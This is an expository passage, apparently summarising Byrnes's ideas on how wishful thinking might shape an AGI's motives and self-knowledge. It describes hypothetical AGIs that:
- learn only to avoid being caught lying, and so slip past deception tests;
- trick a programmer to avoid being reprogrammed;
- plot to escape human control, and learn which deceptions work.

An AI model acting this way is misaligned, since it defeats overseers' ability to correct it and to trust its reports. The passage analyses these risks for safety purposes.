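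An AGI could also be wrong about its own motives. Byrnes points out that the same history of rewards can fit more than one motive. If trainers punish an AGI whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to dislike lying or only to dislike getting caught. Suppose it only dislikes getting caught but likes to think of itself as honest. If its developers ask about its motives, it may sincerely give a false answer, and a test for deliberate deception could miss the problem.

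Wishful thinking might also make an AGI harder to correct. Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening her laptop to reprogram it. It drops the thought of letting her do so, because that would make a cure less likely, and keeps the thought of tricking her. This AGI can resist without false beliefs, but it may also find it unappealing to think that she has found a real mistake in its work. Even an AGI willing to accept correction whenever it was wrong might therefore resist her, because it had failed to recognise its mistake.

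Wishful thinking could occasionally make an AGI less dangerous. Byrnes compares an AGI trying to escape human control to people planning a coup, who usually wait until they are reasonably confident of success. A wishful AGI might become confident too early and fail while people could still stop it. It would be unwise to count on this, however, because an AGI that lies to people would quickly find out whether they believe it. If AGIs learn accuracy the way Byrnes thinks people learn to check for their umbrellas, they could become good judges of which deceptions will work long before they can judge whether their plans for the next fifty years will.
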